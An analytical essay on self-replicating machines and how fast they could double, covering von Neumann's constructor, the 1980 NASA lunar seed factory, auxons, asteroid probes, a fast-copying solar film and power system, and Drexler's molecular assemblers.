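John von Neumann, whose mathematics of growth Binder uses, also worked out the logic of self-copying machines. A common objection was that such a machine would need a description of itself to work from. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that a universal constructor builds whatever a description specifies. Given its own description, it builds another constructor, but the offspring cannot reproduce because it has no description. Von Neumann therefore added a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the full sequence, in which a controller has the copier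 make two copies of the description of all three machines. The constructor uses up one copy building the offspring, and the controller attaches the other to the offspring before releasing it. Living cells do something similar when they read their genes to make proteins and separately copy their DNA.

In one version, von Neumann imagined the machine surrounded by spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instructions call for it, and throws it back if they don't. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out that this machine is supplied with fairly sophisticated parts it doesn't have to make. The report gives the extreme example of a robot that could "reproduce" in seconds because it only has to insert a fuse into another robot to make a duplicate of itself.

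### A 100-tonne seed on the Moon

Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath edited the NASA report, which came out of a ten-week summer study in California in 1980. According to Freitas and Merkle, an earlier working group had shown the appeal of self-copying by calculating that a 100-tonne lunar plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells.

The summer study's main design is a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon, unpacks itself and grows outwards as a disc, starting at 120 metres across. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could carry. Its estimates for the parts of the seed were:

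| Subsystem | What it does | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots | Melt lunar soil into floor slabs with focused sunlight | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separates soil into useful elements, mainly with acid | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | Casts and cuts parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | Stores and joins parts, repairs machines | 6–7 |
| Computer and navigation | Control the factory and guide its robots | 3.2 |
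| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity from a roof of solar cells | 22 |
| **Total** | | **63–146** |

The lower total is too optimistic. It includes only 137 kilograms for the whole fabrication sector, while *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the same report, puts the electronics plant alone at 7 tonnes.

The factory needs about 1.7 megawatts, or 17 watts for every kilogram of its mass. Over a year, it uses about 540 MJ per kilogram of new factory, roughly seven times Binder's figure for aluminium. The factory has about a ninth as much power per kilogram as the duckweed mat in the earlier illustration, and needs 30 times as much energy to make each new kilogram. Together, these differences explain why the factory takes a year to double and the duckweed takes 1.3 days.

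This doesn't confirm the one-year figure, because the team sized the power supply to match it. The energy estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts for the whole seed. Most of that power goes to chemical processing. If the factory could make its parts with as little energy as it takes to make aluminium on Earth, 1.7 megawatts would be enough to copy it in about 52 days.

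### Where the one-year replication time came from

The team took one year "as appropriate", for reasons similar to those behind its choice of 100 tonnes, rather than deriving it from the speed of any machine. It then estimated how much equipment the factory would need to make 100 tonnes of components in that time. Freitas and Merkle, one of whom helped design the factory, also say that the team assumed the one-year figure.

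The estimates can still give a rough replication time if we divide the equipment's mass by its yearly output. Equipment that makes 100 tonnes a year would take about 0.6 years to make its own mass if it weighs 63 tonnes, or about 1.5 years if it weighs 146 tonnes.

These are working years, each equal to two calendar years in the report's growth table. The team presumably expected a solar-powered factory to stop during the lunar night, which lasts about two weeks. The factory would therefore take about two calendar years to copy itself.

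Some steps could go much faster than the schedule requires. The appendix assumes that an average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, so the seed has about a million parts. One casting robot could make moulds for all of them in a year if it spent about 30 seconds on each, and two could do it in six months. Commercial equipment of the time could deposit aluminium sheet almost nine times as fast as the factory needed. The slowest step would set the limit, but the team did not look for the fastest possible schedule.

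Growth also depends on how the factories work together. If each builds only its own replicas, one seed becomes 512 factories after ten working years, including a year for setting up the first. If all finished factories help build the next one, the report's formula gives 12,367. The exponential growth rate then approaches one per working year, a doubling time of about 0.69 working years.

Crowding would eventually slow this growth. In a calculation described by Freitas and Merkle, six-sided factories spread across a flat surface, where neighbours soon enclose the older ones and only those at the edge can keep copying themselves. NASA replied that factories could avoid this by moving materials through the enclosed area or rearranging their machinery. Even then, about three billion seeds would cover the entire Moon.

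### Why the last few per cent of parts matter

Earlier studies had found that space factories that did not copy themselves could make 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", because a factory needs only small amounts of them but cannot work without them. The summer study aimed for a factory that would supply all its own materials, parts and energy, with a plant to make its own chips. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, wrongly gives 90 to 96 per cent as the NASA team's own assumption.

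For materials, the team calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process to obtain enough of each element:

R = O / (E × I)

Here R is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory, O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that processing recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a factory that is half aluminium needs about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. If 1 per cent of the factory is copper, it needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, because the soil contains 14 parts per million of copper.

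A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as US industry in the 1970s would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of factory. The team's design uses only 18 elements, which reduces this to 45 kilograms. With either mix, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would be enough for more than 90 per cent closure, so nearly all the soil is processed to supply the last tenth of the materials. Supplying a factory on Earth would be easier, because it could use concentrated ores and has plenty of carbon and water, which are very scarce in lunar soil.

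A factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. Each new part may require a new machine, which contains parts that require still more machines. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds. The number of additions halves at each step, and the total approaches 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 new kinds on average, the total approaches 10,000, and if each requires one or more, the total grows without limit.

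The NASA team did not work through such a list for its factory. According to the appendix, doing so would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. The team argued instead that most machines consist of familiar parts such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and that four processes could make them: plaster casting, depositing metal vapour, drawing out fibres and cutting with lasers. This argument is reasonable for bolts but much weaker for chips.

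Marinko, a metallurgist, argues that the missing few per cent are the hardest parts to make. He lists semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation, and notes that a chip factory depends on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Furnaces also need heat-resistant linings, which have to be made in a furnace. The NASA team had considered these problems and proposed linings of aluminium oxide and insulation of spun basalt. Marinko's stronger complaint is that no study he knows of has followed such a loop through every process, from raw soil to finished part. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) is more optimistic and considers large self-copying probes feasible with capabilities people could soon have.

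Even a small gap in what a colony can make for itself limits its growth. Suppose a colony of 100-tonne factories makes 95 per cent of its own mass, and rockets bring 100 tonnes of the missing parts each year. Each new factory needs 5 tonnes of these parts, so the colony can build at most 20 a year. If it starts with one factory and doubles every year, it reaches this limit after four or five doublings and then adds the same number each year. Raising closure to 99 per cent would allow 100 new factories a year, enough for only two or three more doublings. As with the workshop that buys its chips, exponential growth can continue only if the supply of missing parts also grows exponentially.

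### Auxons, guided factories and space probes

In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of small robots, called auxons, that would turn desert soil, air and sunlight into more robots and solar panels. As Freitas and Merkle describe the design, the robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on an electrified ceramic track. Some would dig up soil and carry it to ovens, which would separate it into the ten most common elements. Other robots would shape these into parts and assemble them. The colony would double every three to six months.

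Using only common elements reduces how much soil and energy the auxons need, as it does for the lunar factory. But Lackner and Wendt did not show that those elements would be enough to make every part. Freitas and Merkle note that Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the chip plant or the ovens' sensors would be made of. Lackner and Wendt also acknowledged that hydrogen could easily leak from the ovens at 1,800 °C. The doubling time therefore depends on processes that nobody has shown could work together.

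Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, proposes a less independent factory. People would direct it, on site or remotely, and supply its most complicated parts from Earth. Shubov thinks a fully independent factory might need technology that is centuries away.

Shubov's figures for ordinary industrial machines are a check on the designs because they are based on equipment that already exists. A 25-tonne machine that makes thin steel pipe can produce its own mass of pipe in two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. He estimates that metal would pass through about five machines and robotic assemblers, which together would need 12 to 20 days to process their own mass.

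Supplying the energy takes about as long as shaping the metal. Shubov reports designs for large nuclear power stations in space that weigh less than 20 kilograms per kilowatt, and gives 80 MJ per kilogram for a crude method of making aluminium. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a station would take about 19 days to supply the energy to make its own mass of aluminium. A factory consisting only of this power station and the shaping machines would therefore take 31 to 39 days to make its own mass. Mines, smelters, transport and delays would lengthen this time, perhaps greatly, and a machine that has made its own mass of pipe has not made a copy of itself. Even so, these figures give no reason to think that shaping metal would limit a factory to one doubling a year.

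In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a much smaller machine, a space probe weighing less than 100 kilograms. It would collect metal powder from asteroids, mix it with a binder and print parts from the resulting clay. They estimated that the probe could copy about 70 per cent of its mass, or 47 kilograms out of 70. The other 23 kilograms include the chips, sensors, solar cells and wiring, which the first probe would carry from Earth for all its descendants.

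Replication would stop when these supplies ran out, so such a probe could not sustain exponential growth. The design also leaves out the solar cells, whose construction limits how fast a solar-powered economy can double. Borgue and Hein think it could still save money on missions that need more than about a dozen probes, because metal structures would no longer have to be launched. The robots in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) also depend on a supply of electronics and motors, which they install after building frames on an asteroid.

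### Do the designs follow the biological line?

Freitas and Merkle plotted several of these machines on their chart of replication times, which includes a line showing that an organism's replication time rises as the quarter power of its mass. They wrote that the lunar factory, the auxons and an earlier space probe by Freitas all lie close to this line. They took this as a sign that self-copying machines a metre or more across would need months or years to copy themselves without nanoscale manufacturing.

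Their formula allows a more exact comparison:

| Machine | Mass | Replication time | Time on the biological line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years | 10 times faster |
| Auxons | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months | 3 times faster |
| Freitas's probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years | 4 times slower |
| Solid printers | 200–500 kg | 1–3 months | 2.1–2.7 years | 8–32 times faster |

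These differences matter for estimating how fast an economy could grow, though they look small on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass. The probe weighs 4.4 times as much as the lunar factory, so the quarter-power rule predicts that it should take about 1.5 times as long to copy itself. Its estimated copying time is 54 times as long, even though Freitas worked on both designs.

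The first three points are also estimates on paper, and the lunar factory's position depends on its designers' assumption that it would copy itself in a year. If they had assumed three months, the point would have moved further from the line without any change in what machines can do. Agreement between such estimates and biology is therefore weak evidence that the same law governs machines and organisms.

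The 20 kilograms given for the auxons is also about the weight of one robot, without the ovens, track and solar panels. If the smallest complete colony weighed 100 tonnes (an illustrative figure), the line would give ten years, and the auxons would be about 26 times faster than that.

Existing solid printers, which build objects layer by layer, do not copy themselves, and Freitas and Merkle put their "replication" time in quotation marks. We can instead estimate how long a metal printer would take to print its own weight in steel. According to specifications that Shubov collected, a 97-kilogram Desktop Metal printer makes 16 cubic centimetres an hour. Running without stopping, it would take about a month, 20 times faster than the biological line predicts. A 600-kilogram laser printer makes only 1 to 5 cubic centimetres an hour and would take between 21 months and nearly nine years, while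 the line predicts about 2.8 years for a machine of that mass. The printing method matters much more here than the printer's weight.

Freitas and Merkle recognised that mass only partly explains replication time. They noted that a simple LEGO replicator, which researchers had built, was unusually fast for its size. They also listed other factors, such as the number of parts and how disordered the feedstock is. These factors seem more useful for comparing designs than the biological line.

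Freitas and Merkle also argued that large replicators would be a poor investment. Expanding a factory a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years at the speeds they considered plausible. The owner would have to pay skilled operators throughout, and the factory might be obsolete by the end. But this objection concerns profit, and it would be much weaker if machines could replace the operators or if the factory sold some of its output while it grew.

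### What people have built

Physical demonstrations have so far treated making parts and assembling them as separate problems. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts. People supply the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assemble the new printer.

In 2005, Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of cubes that could pick up more cubes and stack them into a copy of itself. The robot did the assembly, but people made the cubes, including their motors and electronics, and placed them where the robot could reach them.

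Lipson, now at Columbia University, took part in a more recent demonstration, *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team built modules that each contain two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets. They joined five into a robot they call a seal and scattered five more nearby. The seal moved to each loose module in turn and attached it magnetically. The new modules then folded into a second seal, which separated from the first and could move by itself. A smaller, three-module robot copied itself the same way.

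The robots made none of their own parts. A human operator chose every step and turn as the robots collected modules, though the final separation followed a program. Zhang and colleagues reported one successful copy of each robot and had not yet tested whether a copy could make another. They plan to replace the operator with automatic control.

The 1980 study proposed a series of tests of progress towards a self-copying factory. First, a robot would have to assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts and install its program in the copy, which would then have to do the same. Next, the robot would also have to assemble other useful products. It would then have to make its own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore and soil. The Columbia robots have not yet passed the first test, because a person controlled them and their copies have not reproduced.

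A more ambitious design could start from an ordinary machine shop, which already makes many kinds of metal part. *It's time for a self reproducing machine*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes a 50-kilogram version called Autofac, with a robot in place of the machinist. It would be one fifth as long, wide and high as a 6,250-kilogram workshop. In the discussion, one participant explained that machining still needed people because no AI system in use could handle a machinist's routine work, such as changing worn cutting tips and clearing tangled metal shavings.

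## A solar power system designed to copy itself quickly

A solar-powered factory has to build the solar panels for its copy as well as the copy itself. The forum commenter who cited energy payback times of one to four years thought such a factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and probably several once it also had to store energy for cloudy weather.

The commenter's figures came from *Energy payback time (EPBT) and energy return on energy invested (EROI)* (2015), a review that collected 232 publications from 2000 to 2013 and kept 11 for its payback figures. Adjusted to the same sunshine and a 30-year lifetime, average payback times ranged from 1.0 years for cadmium telluride panels to 4.1 years for single-crystal silicon panels.

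Newer panels have shorter payback times, about one year according to Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), because manufacturers now use much less silicon per watt. For large American solar farms, *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024), from the US government energy laboratory NREL, gives 0.5 to 1.2 years. The shortest time is for Phoenix and the longest for Seattle, according to an NREL summary. Studies of this kind usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. Counting only the electricity, as an all-solar economy would have to, gives longer times, such as the 1.6 years that Binder derived from input-output tables.

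So the objection is roughly right about the panels now on sale. A payback time of one year would allow a doubling in about eight months, which is slow compared with duckweed. But manufacturers build these panels to last for decades. In Part 4 of his series, Binder asks how short the payback time could become if engineers designed the whole power system to copy itself quickly instead.

### Why the panel has to become lighter

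A shorter payback time requires panels that deliver more power or take less energy to make. Better efficiency can help only a little, since even perfect two-layer cells would deliver less than twice as much power as the 25 per cent cells Binder assumes. The 2015 review similarly predicted that the energy needed to make existing panels would determine which type has the shortest payback time. Estimates of that energy varied more than tenfold between studies.

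The energy needed to make a panel is its mass multiplied by the energy per kilogram, which cannot fall below the thermodynamic minimum. Chemists can calculate this minimum, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, from standard tables. For iron, this is mostly the energy needed to pull oxygen atoms away from the metal in the ore. Binder compared this minimum with actual energy use for 123 materials, and used these values for some of the main ones in his design:

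| Material | Energy used now (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

Copper's minimum energy requirement is below zero because its ore usually contains sulphur, and oxidising the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Miners still have to crush the rock, so a large gap between current energy use and the minimum isn't necessarily easy to close. Titanium producers still use an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

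If every material in Binder's system were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, building the system would take about a quarter to a third of the energy it takes with today's processes. That saving is useful, but too small to cut the copying time from a year to a few days. Mass can be reduced much further, because the layers of a panel can differ in thickness by a factor of thousands, while the energy needed per kilogram varies only by a factor of about ten across most solid materials. Binder therefore made every layer as thin as its function allows.

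### A plastic film that lasts one year

The result looks more like the plastic sheeting farmers spread over soil than like a solar panel. Robots would roll it out on the ground and fix it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite lie between the plastic sheets. Each is half a micrometre thick, enough to absorb about 99 per cent of the light it can use. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared.

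| Part of the film | Mass (g per m²) | Energy to make it (MJ per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filling | 68 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6 | 1.20 |
| Perovskite layers | 5 | 0.29 |
| Contacts, hard coatings and other thin layers | 10 | 0.22 |
| Steel staples | 11 | 0.14 |
| Forming and laminating the film | – | 0.32 |
| **Total** | **about 100** | **about 4.1** |

Most of this energy goes into the plastic that holds the film together and the barriers that keep water away from the perovskite, and little goes into the parts that make electricity.

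At a sunny site, the film would deliver an average of about 40 watts per square metre after losses. The payback time is therefore

4.08 MJ / 40 W = 102,000 seconds, or about 1.2 days.

This is almost the same as the 1.3 days that a duckweed mat takes to gather the energy for a second mat. A kilogram of film takes about 41 MJ to make, more than twice the energy in a kilogram of dry duckweed, but it delivers about 400 watts, two and a half times the rate at which the duckweed stores energy.

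Others had aimed for such a short payback before Binder. *Solar cells with one-day energy payback for the factories of the future*, a 2012 paper, used the same kind of energy accounting to guide the development of a cell that avoids scarce elements and needs little heat to make. The target was enough worldwide production to add a gigawatt of peak capacity every day.

### Cables, converters and batteries

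Unlike duckweed, an industry has to carry its energy to smelters and factories, and it probably needs some of that energy at night.

Each hectare of film would have a converter in the middle, with copper cables carrying current to it. The cables add about 0.5 MJ per square metre of film and the converter adds 1.4 MJ, which lengthens the energy payback time from 1.2 to 1.7 days. Today's best converter switches use silicon carbide, but large crystals of it grow too slowly for a system that doubles in weeks. Binder therefore chose ordinary silicon, although this makes the converter's magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy.

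Building long power lines takes much more energy. A line needs aluminium to carry the current and steel towers to hold up the cables, and making both takes 0.44 MJ for every kilowatt carried one kilometre. Over 1,000 km, that is 0.44 MJ per watt, more than four times the energy needed to make the film that generates the watt. A thicker cable wastes less electricity but takes more energy to make. Higher voltage allows thinner cables but needs taller towers. Binder found the best compromise at around 500,000 volts on each side of the line.

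A battery usually takes much more energy to build than it can hold, because it stores energy in chemical bonds, and making its materials also means making and breaking such bonds. Binder's battery reduces this problem by storing energy in iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. Charging turns the ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again. The battery takes 3.8 MJ to build for each MJ it can deliver. More than a third of that is the energy for the first charge, part of which the battery never returns. It also wastes 45 per cent of the electricity that passes through it. Lithium-ion batteries waste only 10 to 15 per cent but need about ten times as much material.

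To run through the night, the system needs batteries that hold about 12 hours of average output, and about a third more film to make up for the losses. Storage can still save energy over long distances. Without it, a power line has to carry the full midday output and nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line that carries the same average power steadily.

| Distance from film to factory | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
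|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

For the system with storage and 1,000 km of power lines, the film accounts for about 1.8 of the 10.4 days. The batteries add two days, and the converters, cables and lines add almost seven. These additions make the system much slower than duckweed, even without counting factories.

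### What a delay costs

Dividing the energy that goes in by the power that comes out ignores when the energy goes in. A smelter uses electricity to make aluminium days before the finished power line carries any current. In a growing system, this early energy is more expensive, because it could have gone into panels that would already be delivering power. If the system grows at a rate g, energy spent L days before the first power arrives counts e^(gL) times. The growth rate then has to satisfy

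g × T × (average of e^(gL)) = 1

where T is the payback time without delays.

Binder assumed plentiful robots, factories close together and parts that arrive exactly when needed. Under these assumptions, the average delay is only 2.4 days for the 1,000 km system with storage. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but these metals account for only about 4 per cent of the energy, so their delay has little effect. A film that robots finish laying at sunset also produces nothing until morning. The delays lengthen this system's doubling time from about seven days to almost nine, not counting what it takes to build the factories.

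Delays matter more as the payback time gets shorter. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to make and the factories were right next to the film, the payback time without storage would be 0.4 days. The system could then double in about seven hours if there were no delays, but with them it would take 22 hours.

### The factories have to double too

The calculations so far start with the smelters and film plants already built. For the power system to keep doubling, the smelters and film plants have to double too.

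Binder calculated how long each plant must run before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy used to build it. His aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules (2.6 million MJ) to build and uses 62 terajoules a year to make about 810 tonnes of metal, so it reaches that point after about 16 days. Over a full year of use, building the cell would add only about 4 per cent to the energy needed to make its aluminium. In an economy that doubles every 13 days, though, the average machine is less than three weeks old, so cells have had little time to produce metal and building them adds more than 80 per cent.

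Binder made similar estimates for 36 processes. He multiplied each plant's breakeven time by the number of days its process contributes to the payback time, and added up the results. For the 1,000 km system with storage, the total is 154 square days. The growth rate per day, g, then follows from a quadratic equation:

10.4 g + 154 g² = 1

The first term is the share of the system's output that goes directly into new film, lines and batteries, and the second is the share that goes into new factories. Solving for g gives

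g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.054 per day,

or a doubling time of about 13 days. At this speed, 56 per cent of the energy goes into the power system and 44 per cent into the factories that make it.

A few processes account for most of the 154 square days:

| Process | Days of payback time | Breakeven time of the plant | Breakeven time in similar US industry | Contribution (square days) |
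|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 days | 38 days | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 days | 84 days | 29 |
| Making silicon power devices | 0.12 | 151 days | 235 days | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 days | 72 days | 8 |
| Trucks for final delivery | 0.18 | 38 days | 732 days | 7 |
| Machines that install the system | 0.03 | 242 days | 68 days | 6 |

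Factories also take time to build. Binder estimated two to three weeks for most of them and up to five weeks for those that run hottest, because the heat-resistant lining of a smelting cell or kiln can crack if it warms up too fast. These delays and the earlier ones raise the doubling time from 13 to 16 days.

| Design | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
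|---|---|---|---|
| Factories beside the film, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Factories beside the film, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The design with the shortest payback time gains surprisingly little from it because its factories can run only in daylight, so it needs more of them for the same output. When it grows as fast as it can, more than four-fifths of its energy goes into factories, so making the film even thinner would not help much. As the commenter pointed out, long shutdowns are also bad for smelters and chip plants, so the designs with storage are more realistic.

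These times still assume that materials spend no time in transport or storage. Most material goes through two or three transport steps between the mine and the finished system. Binder tested delays of up to 12 days at every step, for the factories' materials as well as the grid's, and the doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month in all four designs.

### What a short life costs, and what runs out

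Replacing panels that last only one year would take little energy. If the 1,000 km system stopped growing and its owners had to rebuild all of it every year, the work would take about 3 per cent of its output, given a payback time of 10.4 days.

The system would have to stop growing soon. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with film would provide about 6,000 terawatts. People use roughly 18 terawatts today, and growing from that to 6,000 would take between eight and nine doublings, or less than five months at 16 days each.

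Some materials would run short much earlier. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which both go into the perovskite, would run out at around 100 terawatts, two and a half doublings above present use. Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it would cost more. Caesium is harder to replace, though Binder thinks perovskites without it should be possible. Tin would run short somewhere below 1,000 terawatts. Copper would last longer, since 1,000 terawatts would take 884 million tonnes, slightly less than present reserves.

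### How sensitive the result is to its assumptions

Nobody has built any large part of this system. Philipps and Warmuth report laboratory efficiencies of up to 26.9 per cent for perovskite cells, but manufacturers do not yet make the two-layer kind on a large scale. Binder's film would also have to survive a year outdoors behind moisture barriers one micrometre thick.

A shorter life would not slow the system much while it is growing fast, because most of the film would be new. If the film lasted only a month, most of it would still be working at any given time, and Binder's equation would give a doubling time of about 13 days, before delays. If perovskite failed altogether and engineers had to use a film with only 10 per cent efficiency that took the same energy to make, the doubling time would be about 15 days. Neither change has a large effect because the film accounts for such a small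 part of the total.

Wind is a similar case. The commenter who raised the payback objection later accepted that the energy needed to make a panel could fall a long way before panels became too fragile to survive a storm. Binder allows 11 grams of steel staples per square metre. If the film needed ten times as much steel, the payback time of the 1,000 km system would rise by only about half a day.

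The battery depends on a catalyst made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, which researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder calls this the battery's biggest open assumption. He estimates that with simpler catalysts the battery would return 50 per cent of the electricity put into it instead of 55 per cent, so the system would need slightly more film and slightly larger converters.

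The factories deserve more suspicion because they have a larger effect and their sizes are harder to check. Binder developed the power system with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and had a later version, Opus 4.8, design the lightest plant that could do each job for a year and estimate its construction time. A language model can easily leave out a pump or a spare part, which would make the plants look lighter than they would be.

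Binder compared the results with US industry statistics. Among the ten most important processes, most plants were between one and six times lighter than their present-day equivalents, and two were heavier. The delivery trucks are the outlier at 19 times lighter, because Binder assumes they run day and night. He repeated the calculation with the amounts of equipment that US industry actually uses, and got a doubling time of 32 days instead of 13. This is the best evidence that the AI model's designs do not determine the overall result, although the statistics average many different products.

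The construction times look more doubtful. Factories now take a year or two to build, while Binder's take a few weeks. If every plant took a year to build, with the energy spread evenly over that year, the 1,000 km system would double in about seven weeks by his method. If the plants were also as heavy as today's, doubling would take about 80 days. That is five times as long as Binder's 16 days, but still much faster than a system built from today's panels.

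### A limit on energy supply only

Binder's 16 days is the shortest possible doubling time for this power system if all its electricity goes into building more of it. An economy would use some of that electricity for other things. If half of it went elsewhere, the equation that includes factories but not delays would give a doubling time of 21 days instead of 13.

A fast-copying solar power system could not by itself make an economy double in weeks, because other industries also limit growth. If those industries kept their existing methods, the economy would take at least five and a half months to double, even with free energy. The system would still remove most of the disadvantage of switching from oil to sunlight.

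Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much below the speed the power system allows. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains. He counts the energy needed to build the trucks and installation machines, but does not test whether industry could make robots and computers at the same pace. In a comment on an earlier part of the series, under the name djbinder, he wrote that growth could be considerably slower if AI systems needed 1,000 times more computing than he assumed, though he expected costs to fall before long.

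His own figures for power electronics give some reason for concern. The silicon devices in the converters account for about 1 per cent of the energy needed to build the system directly, but the plants that make them account for 11 per cent of the energy burden from factories, because each plant must run for 151 days to match the energy that went into building it. Every robot would also need computer chips, which require more elaborate plants than these.

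## Molecular machines and engineered organisms

Binder's solar power system takes one to three weeks to double, partly because its smelters and chip plants need weeks or months to make up for the energy used to build them. Machines the size of molecules might do so in hours. Long before Davidson and Hadshar compared robots with flies and rats, the American engineer Eric Drexler used physics and chemistry to estimate that such machines could copy themselves in about 17 minutes to an hour. A commenter on the Forethought note proposed engineered insects instead, since insects already copy themselves.

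### Why small machines can work faster

A small machine can repeat a movement more often than a large one because its parts travel shorter distances. A robot arm one metre long whose tip moves at 20 centimetres a second takes ten seconds to swing out and back over a total of two metres. At the same speed, an arm 100 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) makes the equivalent movement in a millionth of a second. Freitas and Merkle expected arms of any size to be able to move equally fast, which would let the smaller arm work ten million times as often.

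If copying a machine takes a fixed number of movements, the copying time shrinks with the machine. A metre-long machine that copies itself in a year would take about three seconds to copy itself at a ten-millionth of the size. No engineer could shrink a real machine that way, because a one-millimetre screw would be the size of a single atom. A molecular machine needs its own design, with far fewer and simpler parts than a factory.

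Like small organisms, small machines also have more surface per kilogram, so they can take in feedstock and lose heat faster.

Tiny machines in living cells do work at high frequency, though not nearly as fast as Drexler proposed. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligent AI, gives the example of kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo through cells at up to 200 steps a second. Each step is about 8 nanometres long, so kinesin covers less than two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second, about 100,000 times slower than the arm in the earlier example.

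### Drexler's estimates

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) describes an assembler, a machine that would build things by putting molecules in chosen places. He argued that its arm could add a million atoms a second, because it would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm. At that scale, a million movements a second would be as leisurely as a person moving an arm about once a minute. He supposed that a complete replicator, with its arm and instructions, would contain about a billion atoms. The copying time is then

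1,000,000,000 atoms / 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. Drexler pointed out that bacteria take about as long. After ten hours of such doublings, one replicator would have become more than 68 billion, if the chemicals it fed on lasted.

*Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book, works out parts of the machinery in more detail. It includes an arm about 100 nanometres long, made of about four million atoms, and a one-kilogram manufacturing system that could make a kilogram of product in about an hour. The same division applies to both, and to the protein in a bacterial ribosome:

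| Machine | Atoms in it | Atoms placed per second | Time to place as many atoms as it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator in *Engines of Creation* | 1 billion | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Single arm in *Nanosystems* | 4 million | 1 million | 4 seconds |
| One-kilogram system in *Nanosystems* | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²² | 1 hour |
| Protein part of an *E. coli* ribosome | about 130,000 | about 370 | 6 minutes |

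(The third row treats the system and its product as pure carbon. The ribosome row assumes 17 or 18 atoms per amino acid.)

The arm could handle its own mass in seconds, but the whole system needs an hour because arms would make up very little of it. If every arm placed a million atoms a second, about 14 million billion of them could build a kilogram in an hour, and would together weigh about a gram. The other 999 grams would bring in and sort molecules, join small blocks into larger ones, carry away heat and hold everything in place. As in Binder's economy, where robots are a small part of the capital, speeding up the fastest machines would hardly change the overall doubling time.

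The ribosome places atoms thousands of times more slowly than Drexler's arm, but it contains so few atoms that it makes its own protein in less time than the 1986 replicator would take to copy itself. How fast a replicator copies itself therefore depends as much on its simplicity as on its working speed.

These times cover only assembly from ingredients that someone has already prepared. The 1986 replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals, and the 1992 system takes in a solution of small organic molecules. The times also hold only if nearly every placement succeeds. If one placement in a million went wrong, a billion-atom replicator would contain about a thousand errors, and finding and repairing them would add time.

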